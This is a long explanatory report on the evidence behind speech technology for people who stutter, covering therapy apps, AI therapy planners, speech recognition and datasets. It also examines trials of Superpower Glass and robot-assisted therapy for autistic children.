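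That one relapse was among the 19 people who remained of the 40 who had started. If all 21 who left had relapsed, the rate would be 55% instead of 5%. Most left because they had moved or could not keep up the visits, so the true rate is probably below 55%, but nobody knows by how much. The study had no comparison group and never measured stuttering. Participants gave their ratings in sessions run by the therapist who had treated them, and they may have been reluctant to say that the treatment had worn off.

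*Intensive speech-language pathology therapy with adults who stutter* did measure both speech and its effect on people's lives. After thirty one-hour sessions, five a week, participants stuttered less, spoke faster and reported that stuttering affected their lives less. The study had only four participants and, again, no comparison group. *A descriptive analysis of assessment measures* studied a single client, who had not relapsed seven months after therapy but said he needed more of it to keep his gains.

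These studies suggest that many adults can learn to stutter less, but that many of them will need to keep practising to maintain the improvement. The evidence that stuttering less improves their lives is much weaker, partly because researchers have often not measured it.

### Young children are a separate case

Most young children who begin to stutter stop, with or without an app. *Virtual Speech Therapist* (Sheikh, Marmaroli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed children from the general population, in which 65% of those who stuttered had recovered by the age of seven. Almudhi cites recovery rates ranging from 6.3% to 94% across studies, with an average of 58.7%.

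Suppose a company gives a practice app to 100 four-year-olds who stutter, and 65 of them are fluent at seven. The company could advertise a 65% success rate even if all 65 would have become fluent without the app. Only a comparison with similar children who did not use it would show whether it helped. Change & Impact, a US advocacy group, states that early therapy with a specialist leads to a higher rate of recovery. That may well be true, but testing it requires the same kind of comparison.

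Recovery is also hard to define. Almudhi describes research in which 39% of participants had changed status when reassessed in adolescence or early adulthood. Some participants considered themselves recovered although they still stuttered a little, while others barely stuttered but did not consider themselves recovered.

### What a syllable count leaves out

The usual measure of success is the percentage of syllables stuttered. Someone who stutters on 15 syllables out of 300 scores 5%, and a treatment that brings this down to 1% looks excellent. But the speaker might reach the same 1% by talking easily, by monitoring every sound, or by swapping difficult words for easy ones, which is covert stuttering.

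Constantino and colleagues (2020) proposed also measuring spontaneity, meaning how little planning and effort speech takes. The petition against Impulse cites their paper, *The speaker's experience of stuttering*, for the claim that fluency often feels quite different to people who stutter than to other people, because they have to work for it. On this view, someone who says "pain au chocolat" smoothly after ten seconds of silent rehearsal has had a worse conversation than someone who blocks on it and carries on.

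Tichenor and Yaruss (2019) asked adults who stutter to define stuttering. Many described it more as an experience than a sound, including the anticipation of getting stuck, the loss of control and the feelings that follow. If they are right, a treatment can remove most of the audible stuttering and leave most of the condition in place.

Counting stuttered syllables is still useful because it can be done by someone who does not know which participants had the treatment, whereas people who have spent months in therapy may want to report that it worked. Many clients also come to therapy because of their blocks, and a study that ignored these would miss what they had asked for help with. It therefore makes sense to measure audible stuttering, effort and participation in daily life together. Almudhi's study measured only satisfaction with one's speech, which could rise because someone stutters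 less or because they mind stuttering less.

### Therapy that does not aim at fluency

Stutter-affirming therapy tries to make it easier to speak while stuttering. Clients may stutter on purpose in a shop to find out that they can cope with the reaction, practise saying words they usually avoid, or learn to tell a new colleague that they stutter. One example is the CARE Model, named for communication, advocacy, resilience and education. Its developers argue that shame and avoidance develop when a child learns that good communication means fluent speech, and that a therapist can prevent them by never teaching that link.

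This is plausible, but it predicts how children will feel years later, so testing it would take a long study. The evidence for adults is stronger on well-being than on speech. *Inquiry Based Stress Reduction (IBSR) Improves Overall Stuttering Experience* reports a randomised trial of a 12-week workshop in which people who stutter learned to question their stressful thoughts. Participants improved on a questionnaire covering their reactions to stuttering, their daily communication and their quality of life. They also became less anxious and more satisfied with life, and the gains were still there a month later.

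The trial did not measure fluency, and a month is a short follow-up for a condition that lasts decades. Because the workshop taught a general method of stress reduction, the trial is evidence that people can feel better about stuttering without fluency training, but weaker evidence for any particular affirming therapy. Supporters of fluency training can fairly point out that it has been tested in more trials, though supporters of affirming therapy can reply that many of those trials measured the wrong thing. There is currently some evidence that other approaches change how people feel about their stuttering, and stronger evidence that fluency training changes how they sound.

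### AI therapy planners

Newer AI tools go beyond a metronome and try to plan the therapy. In the Virtual Speech Therapist, which Sheikh and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, one program checks a recording for repetitions, prolongations, blocks and interjections, and another transcribes the words. A Google Gemini model then drafts a therapy plan. A second Gemini agent reviews the draft for safety, clinical sense and fit with the evidence, and the first revises it, normally for two rounds. A speech therapist then approves the plan, rejects it or sends it back with comments.

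The instructions to the model cover fluency shaping, stuttering modification, avoidance reduction and cognitive behavioural approaches. They also include rules of thumb, such as that repetitions may lead to fluency-shaping exercises and blocks to stuttering modification. Sheikh and colleagues say that their study did not test whether these pairings are right.

The planner depends on a detector that often fails on blocks, scoring 32% on a scale where 100% would mean finding every block with no false alarms. The detector was trained on three-second podcast clips and processes only audio, so it cannot detect a silent block, a grimace or a word the speaker has avoided. The system shows the therapist a high, medium or low confidence rating, but it writes a plan even when the rating is low. The bakery customer, who blocks silently and then orders something else, might get a plan for a mild stutter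 with a few repetitions. The critic agent probably wouldn't catch the error, because it works from the same faulty description of the customer's speech.

Sheikh and colleagues tested the planner on 16 recordings of adults that one of the colleagues, Gonçalo Leal, had collected earlier at his clinic in Portugal. An expert therapist then assessed the plans. This can show whether a plan looks sensible to a professional, but not whether it would help anyone, because the people in the recordings did not follow the plans. Sheikh and colleagues say that clients should not use the system unsupervised, though a working version is available on the web.

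Neither Impulse nor the Virtual Speech Therapist has the kind of outcome data that exists for ordinary therapy. Impulse has user ratings and testimonials. The Virtual Speech Therapist has a professional's opinion of its drafts, and its design is more careful because it keeps a therapist in charge and its developers state its limits.

### The case for offering practice anyway

Defenders of these tools point out that many people cannot get therapy. Cheil argues that Impulse is needed because Spain's public health system does not cover speech therapy. The agency puts the price of a private session at about €50, according to Cannes Lions, so thirty sessions, as in the intensive course above, would cost about €1,500. Change & Impact says that in the United States, families go without therapy because of the cost and schools lack specialists in stuttering.

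People who stutter can get help from a therapist without travelling. *Telehealth versus face-to-face delivery of speech language pathology services* combines two stuttering trials, one with adults and one with very young children. People who saw a therapist remotely stuttered about as much afterwards as people who went in person, and the difference was still close to zero at 18 months. In the adult trial, the two groups rated their own stuttering at 2.3 and 2.4 on a nine-point scale. Both groups had a human therapist, so the trials don't test whether patients can do without one.

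Defenders also point out that many people who stutter want to be more fluent. The petition itself says that this wish is not wrong in a world that punishes stuttering. Mynewsdesk's *World wide call for the right to stutter*, a declaration by stuttering organisations, accepts that individuals may try to speak differently but objects to society expecting it of them. In Stutter.ca's *Stuttering and Serendipity*, Tom Lovett writes that people who stutter differ in how much they value fluency. In the same collection, Justyna Majewska recalls believing for almost forty years that fluent speech would have made her braver and made it easier to find a job. Her strongest memories are of people who could not wait for her to finish speaking.

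These arguments justify building and testing practice apps, and offering one if it works. The most promising use is probably maintenance, because people who have learned a technique with a therapist need regular practice to keep it, and an app is available every day at almost no cost. A useful trial would take adults who have just finished a course of therapy, give half the app, and compare the two groups a year later on stuttering, speaking effort and how much they take part in conversations.

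Until someone runs such a trial, how a company describes its app matters a great deal. If it advertises a beat on the wrist as the only proven therapy, a user who practises for months and still stutters has good reason to think the fault is their own.

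## What do people who stutter want speech technology to do?

People who stutter repeatedly tell researchers that they want devices to let them finish speaking, whereas practice apps and speech correctors change how they sound. Many also want text without the stutters, some want help with fluency, and some want captions that keep every repetition. The mix of answers depends on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

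### Smooth text, patient devices and fluency exercises

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers build with what people ask for. It reviews 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech, published between 2010 and October 2025. Fewer than 20% reported any collaboration with people who stutter or with speech therapists. Most of that collaboration was on collecting and labelling data, and only seven papers involved either group in evaluating a system. Some researchers may have consulted people without mentioning it, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

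The most popular line of research is software that identifies stutters. The review found 72 papers with "detection" in the title, but only six of them built systems that find when a stutter starts and stops. Most of the others sorted short clips by the kind of stutter in them. Toyin and colleagues also surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 therapists. Among those with a clear preference, roughly 65% of the people who stutter and 80% of the therapists favoured a tool that gives the timing of stutters. Such a tool could show someone which words or meetings give them the most trouble.

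About 42% of the respondents who stutter, or 17 people, used no voice-based AI. Users often described assistants such as Siri as "not very accessible" or "not at all accessible", and a recurring complaint was that the device stopped listening during a block or a repetition. Toyin and colleagues call this "impatient ASR" (automatic speech recognition) and say it leads many people to avoid voice tools. That is likely true of some of the 17, but others may prefer typing.

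The respondents who stutter generally found intended transcripts more useful than verbatim ones, while the therapists preferred verbatim ones for their clinical work. People who stutter were also enthusiastic about fluency support. One asked for "a dynamic app with exercises that help regulate stuttering" that would also show the words they stumble on most. Toyin and colleagues don't report how many people wanted such an app, but the request does show that the organisations that petitioned against Samsung's Impulse were not speaking for everyone who stutters.

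### What community researchers heard

A second body of work comes from AImpower.org, the nonprofit whose researchers also wrote much of the critique of speech correction. *The World is Designed for Fluent People* (Wu, 2023) draws on interviews about video calls with 13 adults who stutter in the United States and Britain. A silent block on a call can look like the end of a turn, so other people start talking or the software moves on. Many interviewees relied on body language and eye contact, which video calls support poorly. Seeing themselves stutter in the self-view window was also a major discomfort.

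They also liked that video calls let them speak from a familiar room and choose how many faces to see on the screen. One programme manager said that the idea of a live TED talk was frightening but that giving a half-hour presentation over the computer had been a pleasure. Calls also made it easier to hide a stutter. Two interviewees turned off the microphone and camera to rehearse what they were going to say. A postdoctoral researcher hid his stutter throughout a video job interview because he thought stuttering would make him a less desirable candidate.

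Wu objects to delayed-feedback devices, whisper converters and software that suggests easier words, because they "fix" or mask stuttering and so reinforce the idea that it is inferior. This objection comes from Wu's review of existing tools, and the interviewees' views were more mixed. Interviewees who valued a mute button for rehearsing were not necessarily asking for software that replaces their voice. But a candidate who hides a stutter to get a job might well want a tool that Wu opposes.

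In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) worked with eight people to write rules for labelling stuttered speech. Four of them had donated recordings, and they reviewed the labels on their own speech with several uses in mind, including captions, smart speakers, text messages and therapy. These four wanted text without stutters for commands, messages and conversations with family or friends who already knew how they spoke. They saw more value in keeping the stutters in conversations with strangers.

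Tatianna, a small business owner, once had a job interview in which her stutter was mistaken for a lack of competence. She wished she had an accurate record of the interview as evidence. Adedotun, a medical student, imagined captions that mark when someone is stuttering, so that the listener knows whether the speaker is still getting a word out. In a video call, the other person would then know not to interrupt during a silent block. Amina, a PhD student, felt that a verbatim transcript reflected part of her identity.

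### Why the answers differ

Recruitment explains some of the difference. Therapists helped write the questionnaire for Toyin and colleagues and sent it out through their clinical and professional networks and local communities, in English and Spanish. People reached this way are more likely than others to be in therapy or to have had it, and so to be interested in exercises. Tang and colleagues recruited two AI professionals from their own network. Their four speakers had already given recordings to AImpower's project, and two of them volunteered for stuttering organisations. People who chose to record their stutter for a public cause are probably more comfortable than most with seeing it written down.

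Wu's sample falls somewhere between these. Wu recruited through online therapy groups, stuttering events and social contacts, deliberately starting with women's, bilingual and minority groups. Several interviewees described their stutter as covert, and most did not usually tell colleagues about it, which fits with their appreciation of ways to hide it.

How the question was asked probably mattered as much. Toyin and colleagues asked people to rate each kind of transcript, while Tang and colleagues asked about one situation at a time. Someone who wants clean text for everyday messages, and a verbatim transcript once a year for a talk about stuttering, would rate the intended version higher in the survey and ask for both in the interview, so the two results are compatible. Most people seem to want smooth text most of the time, and some of them want to be able to turn the smoothing off.

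None of these researchers drew a random sample, and their samples include few people with severe stutters or people who have no contact with therapists or stuttering groups. Most of Toyin and colleagues' respondents rated their stutter as mild to moderate, and none of Wu's interviewees stuttered severely during the interview. This is a serious gap because speech recognition works worst for people who stutter severely.

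### How recognisers fail

A voice assistant can fail in its endpointer, which decides when the speaker has finished, or in its recogniser, which turns the sound into words. Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple tested both in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023). They surveyed 61 American adults who stutter, 18 of them severely, and collected recordings from 91 people. Each of the 91 spoke 121 commands, and most also spoke ten made-up text messages.

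Of the 59 survey participants who had used a voice assistant, 61% said that being cut off kept them from using it more, and 58% said that it did not understand them well enough. One participant said that a smart speaker's intolerance of pauses made them feel they had to rush, "which makes my speech worse". Cutting people off during blocks can therefore cause more blocks.

Apple's standard endpointer, which decides when a speaker has finished, was set to cut off 3% of utterances from the general public. On recordings from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, it cut off nearly a quarter, and seven people had more than half of their utterances cut off. People who blocked more often were cut off more often. Blocks had no clear relationship with errors in the transcribed words, but repeated syllables had a very strong one. Two people with equally severe stutters may therefore need different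 fixes, since someone who mainly blocks needs the device to wait, while someone who mainly repeats syllables needs it to stop transcribing the fragments as words.

Most errors on stuttered speech are extra words, which arise because a recogniser picks words based on both the sound and which words are likely to follow one another. The first syllable of "become", said three times, sounds like a short word said three times. In an example from Lea and colleagues, someone gets stuck on the start of "Add apples to my grocery list", and the recogniser produces "had had balls to my grocery list", making three errors in a six-word command.

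The average word error rate was 4.8% for people with mild stutters, about the same as for the general public, but 13.6% for moderate stutters and 49.2% for severe ones. Assistants misread commands much less often, in 18.4% of cases for severe stutters, because they can sometimes pick the right action from a garbled transcript. Dictation can't compensate for errors this way. One participant complained that "all my disfluencies are written down" in text messages, which made no sense, so the participant had to type them instead.

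Recognisers were improving before then and have improved since. Lea and colleagues ran the same recordings through Apple's public models from 2017 to 2022, and the error rate fell from 29.5% to 19.9%. Sridhar and Wu found that Whisper's large-v3 model, released in late 2023, still had nearly twice the error rate on stuttered clips (42.0%, against intended transcripts) as on fluent ones (23.0%). The previous version's rate on stuttered clips was 48.9%. Large-v3's rates are high partly because the clips lasted only three seconds, but clip length less easily explains the gap between stuttered and fluent speech.

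In the newest study, the 2026 comparison by Toyin and colleagues described earlier, the two lowest error rates on intended speech were about 14% and 16%. These are much lower than Sridhar and Wu's figures, but the recordings are different, so the drop does not measure progress. The study also had no fluent speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gap between them and people who stutter remains.

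The remaining errors can be bad. One speaker trying to say "I had therapy" repeated the start of "therapy" several times, and Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors, and repetitions of part of a syllable or of several syllables caused the most. This matches what Lea and colleagues found three years earlier.

### Waiting longer

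A device's endpointer continually estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, and the device stops recording when the estimate passes a threshold. The simplest way to reduce cut-offs is to raise that threshold so the device waits longer. Lea and colleagues set three higher thresholds using recordings from 50 other people who stutter, then tested them on the 41.

| Threshold | Utterances cut off | Typical delay after the speaker finishes |
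|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Set for mild stutters | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Set for moderate stutters | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Set for severe stutters | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The mild setting prevents about four-fifths of the cut-offs and adds 1.2 seconds of waiting. The wait is worthwhile for someone who otherwise has to repeat every fourth command, but it would annoy many people who don't stutter, which is a reason to make the setting optional. The severe setting works for almost everyone, but three seconds of silence after every request would make conversation slow.

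Another solution is to let people hold down a button while they talk and release it when they have finished, as some phones do. All 27 survey participants who had used such a device found this useful, and 14 found it extremely useful. Some said they no longer felt rushed. But the user needs a free hand and must be able to reach the button, so this doesn't work for talking to a device across the kitchen.

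Newer systems also use the meaning of what the person has said so far to help decide whether a sentence is over, which *Voice Agents* (2026) calls "semantic endpointing". If someone says "I'd like to order a" and goes silent, the sentence is plainly unfinished. *TurnBench* (2026), a test of conversational turn-taking, found that detectors based on sound alone triggered too readily, while detectors that also used words kept false alarms within the test's limit.

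This should help people who block in the middle of a phrase, but it is unlikely to be enough. Apple's standard endpointer already took into account how likely each word was to be the last, and it still cut off nearly a quarter of the utterances. Someone who says "Play some music" and then blocks before "by Bach" has already produced a complete command, and nothing in the words indicates that more is coming.

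### Adapting the recogniser

Lea and colleagues also reduced word errors without retraining the recogniser. They changed a few settings to give more weight to likely word sequences and a larger penalty to inserted words. The average error rate for the 41 speakers fell from 25.4% to about 12.4%. They then added a cleaning step that removed "oh", which was how the recogniser usually transcribed fillers, and deleted repeated words unless the repetition was normal English, as in "we had had many discussions". This brought the rate down to 9.9%, and the share of commands that the assistant misinterpreted fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

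A recogniser that gives more weight to likely phrases will sometimes mistranscribe a speaker who says something less likely. The tuning improved the transcripts of 43% of utterances with repeated syllables and made about 4% worse. The method also removes stutters on purpose, which suits someone setting a timer, but Tatianna would have wanted them kept in a record of her job interview.

Fine-tuning goes further and continues training the recogniser on stuttered speech. As described earlier, this cut a small Whisper model's error rate from about 34% to 9%. *Fine-Tuning ASR for Stuttered Speech* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) compares training one model on many speakers with training a separate model for each person. A personal model makes sense because stutters vary so much between people, but each user would first have to supply recordings of their own speech.

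Recordings of stuttered speech are scarce, so many researchers make artificial ones. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on synthetic stuttered speech. The version trained only on stuttered speech made fewer errors, even on fluent recordings, than one trained on a mixture of stuttered and fluent speech. This is encouraging for people who worry that adapting a recogniser to stuttering will make it worse for everyone else. However, a model that recognises synthetic stutters may not recognise real ones, which come with strained breathing, changes of speed and last-minute changes of word. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) uses a stricter test for Mandarin. It trains recognisers on several combinations of real and synthetic stutters and scores them all on recordings of real speakers.

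### Recordings from the community

Researchers may not need to rely so heavily on synthetic speech. The people who stutter in the 2026 survey were very willing to donate recordings, yet 28% of the data-focused papers in the accompanying review worked on large synthetic datasets. One reason is that real recordings take a lot of work to label. *AS-70* (2024) describes Mandarin recordings of 72 adults who stutter, in conversation and reading voice commands. Fifteen people who do not stutter labelled the recordings. An author who stutters trained them and the other checkers in repeated rounds until there was nothing left to correct. Labelling took about three times as long as it does for fluent speech.

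The training was meant to avoid a problem in the SEP-28K dataset of podcast clips, where annotators who were not clinicians had labelled the stutters from written descriptions and examples. Sridhar's relabelling, mentioned earlier, changed the labels on 653 of 2,621 clips. In 288 clips, the original annotators had marked a stretched sound and he had not, while the reverse was true in 35. A long "ummmm" from someone who is thinking, for example, is easy to mistake for a stutter.

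The original labels were also unreliable by the dataset's own measure of agreement. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the annotators scored only 0.11 for stretched sounds, compared with 0.62 for repeated words. But the corrected labels depend mostly on the judgment of one person, Sridhar, who is also one of the two AI professionals whose criticisms of the dataset Tang and colleagues report. Their study therefore can't count as independent confirmation.

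Their study adds an account of what a person who stutters may notice. Sridhar compared a block to a jammed door that has to be bumped again and again, and a stretched sound to a heavy door that opens slowly. Using this distinction, he labelled a repeated, drawn-out "how" as a block. When he and Wu listened to another clip together, he felt a slight block that Wu could not hear, even after they replayed it. Tatianna said one of her own recordings sounded like repetitions but was in fact a block, so sometimes only the speaker knows which it is.

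The labelling rules also let developers train and test for both intended and verbatim transcripts with a single set of labels. An annotator writes "[pr-pr-pr-]prepared", with the stuttered part in brackets. Deleting the brackets and their contents gives the intended version, and deleting only the brackets gives the verbatim one. Wagner and colleagues have shown that one model can switch between styles, so a captioning service could let the speaker choose before each call.

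Tang and colleagues also warn developers against trimming silence from training recordings. This common practice removes silent blocks along with empty stretches, so a recogniser trained on the trimmed recordings has no examples of a person who has gone quiet but has not finished speaking. Who runs the recording session may matter too. In their broader paper on AI and disability, Tang and colleagues note that people may stutter less openly in front of someone who does not stutter, so a dataset can miss the speech that researchers set out to collect.

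### Is there still a reason to change the voice?

When the listener is a machine, it is usually better to adapt the machine than to convert the person's speech. A converter like STEAMROLLER has to work out the intended words before it can speak them fluently. Once software has those words, a smart speaker can act on them and a phone can type them, so a synthetic voice only adds delay. On video calls, captions let the other person read the words while hearing the speaker's own voice.

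The exception is a machine that the speaker can't adapt, such as a bank's phone menu. The bank decides how long the menu waits and which recogniser it uses. Until the bank changes those settings, a converter on the caller's phone might help the caller get through, provided it doesn't invent words. People with the most severe stutters may also need more than a better recogniser. After Lea and colleagues' repairs, one participant's error rate fell from 40.4% to 13.0%, which still leaves about one wrong word in eight.

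When people who stutter talk to other people, being understood is seldom the main problem. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 57 of the 61 participants said that friends and close contacts always or usually understood them, and 41 said the same of strangers. About a third were less sure that strangers understood them, and a clearer voice or captions might help in those conversations. For the rest, fluent audio would mostly reduce listeners' impatience or prejudice, which better speech recognition does not affect.

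Neither repair helps with some of the reasons people gave for avoiding voice technology. Twenty-two of the 59 voice assistant users did not want other people to hear them talking to the assistant, and people nearby still hear the speaker when software changes the signal inside a phone. Thirteen said that speaking took too much physical effort. When asked to imagine technology that understood them perfectly, 53 of the 61 were at least somewhat interested, but several people still preferred to type.

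There is good evidence that people who stutter want devices that wait for them to finish speaking, and that many want the stuttering removed from dictated text. There is much less evidence about whether they want technology that makes their voice sound fluent. The 23 people who tried STEAMROLLER mostly liked it, but they had agreed to test a speech corrector, so they may have been more open to one than other people who stutter. Toyin and colleagues treat speech correction as a separate research area but do not report how their respondents rated it. Someone who wants repetitions removed from a text message may be quite happy to stutter on the phone.

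## What do AI glasses and robots teach autistic children, and does it work?

Autistic children have less say over the technology they use than adults who stutter, who can tell researchers what they want from a device and switch it off when it annoys them. Adults usually decide that a child of four or eight should practise looking at faces, taking turns or copying movements, and the child then does so with smart glasses or a robot.

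Researchers have tested both AI glasses and robots with autistic children in randomised trials and found some gains. However, the best-known result for the glasses comes from reports by parents who knew which group their child was in, and few of the researchers checked whether the gains lasted.

### How Superpower Glass works

Dennis Wall of Stanford University and his colleagues Catalin Voss and Nick Haber built Superpower Glass on Google Glass, a spectacle frame with a camera, a speaker and a tiny display at the edge of the wearer's vision. They describe it in IEEE Spectrum's *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*. The camera films the people around the child and sends the video to a parent's phone, because the glasses tend to overheat if they analyse it themselves. When software on the phone finds a face, the edge of the display lights up green. A second program, the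 classifier, then labels the expression as happiness, anger, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust, contempt (which the app calls "meh") or neutral. The glasses show a matching emoji or word, and can speak the name of the emotion.

The makers give the example of Jimmy, a boy whose mother is rushing to make dinner and has piled the silverware on the counter. Jimmy starts putting each fork back in its slot in the drawer. His mother shouts, he looks up, and an angry emoji appears. He may then stop and ask her what is wrong, and later they can watch the video together on the phone.

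Families also play two games. In "Capture the Smile", the child tries to make someone smile or show another emotion. In "Guess the Emotion", a relative acts out a feeling and the child names it. Sessions last 20 minutes and take place a few times a week for six weeks. After that, the child is supposed to manage without the glasses.

The glasses often mislabel emotions. *Occhiali ad alta tecnologia per il miglioramento della socializzazione nei bambini* (Bertoldi, Brutti and colleagues, 2020), an appraisal by a reading group in Verona for an Italian paediatric journal, gives the classifier's accuracy as 72%, so more than one label in four is wrong. Wall and his colleagues note that most emotion-recognition software is used to measure how audiences react to advertisements, where misreading a few people matters little, but glasses that misread a child's parents are useless. Their solution is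 to store an image of each relative's neutral face and classify only the changes from it, so that a grandfather with a permanently furrowed brow is not always labelled angry.

Even a perfect classifier would label only the expression. If Jimmy's mother smiled while upset, the glasses might label her as happy.

The glasses train children to look at faces as well as to name emotions. The makers added the green light to show children when the camera had found a face, but they came to see it as a treatment in itself because it gives feedback whenever the wearer looks at someone. One parent wrote to the team, "My son is looking into my face." The parent's delight is easy to understand, but the message doesn't describe what the change was like for the boy.

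### One result out of four

Voss and colleagues published the main trial of the glasses in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019. They recruited 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who lived near Stanford. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that breaks a skill into small steps and rewards the child for each correct response. Forty children used the glasses as well, and 31 continued with ABA alone. The children with glasses were supposed to use them in four sessions a week for six weeks, three with a parent and one with their therapist.

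The researchers chose four main outcomes. Bertoldi and colleagues describe how each one worked.

| Outcome | Source of the score | Result for the glasses group |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland scale, socialisation part | Interview with a parent or carer | 4.58 points better than the control group |
| Social Responsiveness Scale | Questionnaire completed by a carer | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |
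| NEPSY-II facial emotions | Child identifies feelings in photographs of children | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |
| Emotion Guessing Game | Child names 40 expressions acted out live | Slightly better, but not statistically significant |

Testing four outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. The Vineland result met that threshold, with a p-value of 0.005. The general population averages 100 on the Vineland, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, so the gain of 4.58 points, though real, is modest.

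The glasses teach children to recognise emotions, but the two tests of that skill showed no reliable benefit. The only clear gain was in parents' reports. The person who scored the outcomes did not know which children had the glasses, but the parents did, and the control group had no dummy pair. In The Transmitter's *Tech firm’s ‘Superpower Glass’ for autism not so super, experts say*, the neuroscientist Rebecca Jones says that seeing a child in the glasses may have changed how parents perceived the child's behaviour. Her research found that taking part in a study alters parents' answers even when the child gets no treatment.

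The children also used the glasses on only about 12 of the 24 planned days, which at 20 minutes a day is around four hours of practice. Thirteen of the 40 children in the glasses group and six of the 31 controls dropped out before the end of the treatment phase. Another 16 left during the follow-up, so the trial lost 35 of its 71 participants. Most of those who left had found the device difficult to use.

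The Vineland gain had disappeared six weeks after the treatment ended, The Transmitter reports. By then the control group could also try the glasses, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. Even so, losing the gain that soon is a poor result for a therapy meant to teach a lasting skill.

Bertoldi and colleagues list one further outcome, a questionnaire on which carers report a child's behaviour problems. Of the outcomes they list, this is the closest to a measure of wellbeing. They list no measure of masking, adverse effects or the child's opinion of the glasses. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, suggests that the low use and the drop-outs may be signs of what children think of the glasses, since they may find them uncomfortable or feel that they get in the way of talking normally.

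Green also calls the trial "science's use as a marketing exercise". Some of the researchers co-own the patent with Stanford and would earn money from sales, and Wall founded Cognoa, which has the exclusive licence. These financial interests are a good reason to want an independent trial, but they don't make the results false. Four hours of practice may be too little to test the idea fairly.

### What came after the glasses trial

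In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the glasses "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a product's review but is not an approval. A year later, Wall and his colleagues wrote that they were confident the system worked, "but to be honest, we don't really know why". They suggested that the emotion labels might help, the green light might draw attention to faces, or the games might simply give families more time together.

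They had already started a trial to find out. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass*, Stanford planned to give 20 children aged four to eight one of two versions of the software for four weeks, one focused on looking at faces and the other on recognising emotions. No group would play the same games without the glasses, so the trial could not have tested the third explanation. Its main outcomes again came from parents, who knew what their child was using. Syfrah (2019), a site that tracks trials, lists the study as terminated, with its last visits in May and July 2020. The pandemic may have been the cause, because families had to travel to Stanford for assessments.

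An earlier home study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, followed 14 families who kept the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks. Twelve families reported more eye contact, and the children got better at the guessing game, but the study had no control group. Children who had the glasses for longer did not improve more. The researchers suggest the system may work equally well however long a family has it. The same pattern would appear if something else caused the improvement, such as becoming familiar with the test, although 14 children are too few to tell.

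Researchers studying a rival system did more to find out what children thought. In *Second Version of Google Glass as a Wearable Socio-Affective Aid*, they let eight autistic children aged 6 to 17 try Google Glass, one of the headsets that can run the Brain Power company's autism software, and interviewed both the children and their carers. Bertoldi and colleagues cite another study of the Brain Power system, in which 16 of 18 autistic children and young adults wore the glasses without reporting any negative effects. These studies show that many autistic children will tolerate the hardware, but they don't test the effects of weeks of training.

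Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that the glasses address the right problem. She told The Transmitter that most autistic children can recognise emotions but struggle to connect an emotion to its context and know what to do about it. That fits the research on verbally fluent autistic adults mentioned earlier, as well as the makers' own example. Jimmy might have recognised his mother's anger from the shouting without the emoji, which doesn't show him that she is angry about the forks or whether she wants him to help or leave the kitchen.

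### Robots as practice partners

Robots appeal to therapists because they can repeat the same gesture fifty times in exactly the same way, and because their faces and voices give a child far less to interpret than a person's do. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati count 304 studies between 2001 and 2024 that present a robot for autism support. Most of the early studies used short, tightly structured sessions in laboratories or clinics.

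*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the more rigorous trials, which grew out of DREAM, a European research project that ran from 2014 to 2019. The robot taught joint attention (looking at what another person is looking at or pointing to), imitation (copying an action, such as a wave) and turn-taking. David and colleagues chose these skills because they expect more complex social skills to develop from them.

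*The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, which appears to be the first trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes two groups that both did structured exercises derived from ABA and cognitive behavioural therapy. In one group, a therapist led the exercises and rewarded the child's responses. In the other, a partly autonomous robot did so while a therapist supervised. The trial therefore tested whether it matters who delivers the exercises, but not whether the skills they teach are worth teaching.

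In the first trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 clinic sessions, two a week. The second trial had 63 children with an average age of 5.9 and only five sessions, and it used a simpler, portable set-up meant for schools and homes. In both trials, David and colleagues found that the robot and the standard treatment had "equivalent outcomes".

Researchers who run an equivalence trial first decide how large a difference between treatments would matter. Suppose they choose three points on a skills test, and the robot group scores one point below the therapist group. If the plausible range for the true difference runs from 2.5 points below to half a point above, every difference in that range is too small to matter, so the treatments count as equivalent. If the range runs from six points below to four points above, the trial was too small to show whether they are equivalent.

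Two treatments can also have equivalent results because neither does much. Young children change quickly, and some of the children would have got better at taking turns over six weeks without any therapy. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports the researchers' caution that no group went untreated, but its headline omits this. The concern is greatest for the second trial, because five sessions are very few for any therapy.

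In the clinic, children did engage more with the robot than with a therapist, as measured by smiling and eye contact, and in the second trial they imitated the robot more readily than a person. But smiles and eye contact are questionable measures of engagement. Many autistic people listen better when they look away, so a child could be absorbed in an exercise and score badly. Measuring engagement this way also means taking one of the behaviours that critics object to teaching as a sign that the teaching is going well.

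David and colleagues make one of the main arguments for robots, that they could reduce therapists' workload. But according to Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a therapist supervised the robot in these trials, so the trials don't show that a clinic could treat more children with the same staff. The portable version might make this possible if a parent or teaching assistant could run it.

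Byford also notes that the researchers consulted parents, teachers and children about the design of the trials. The published summary of the results covers skills, autism symptoms and engagement. It includes no measure of wellbeing, masking or adverse effects, and no opinions from the children about the therapy.

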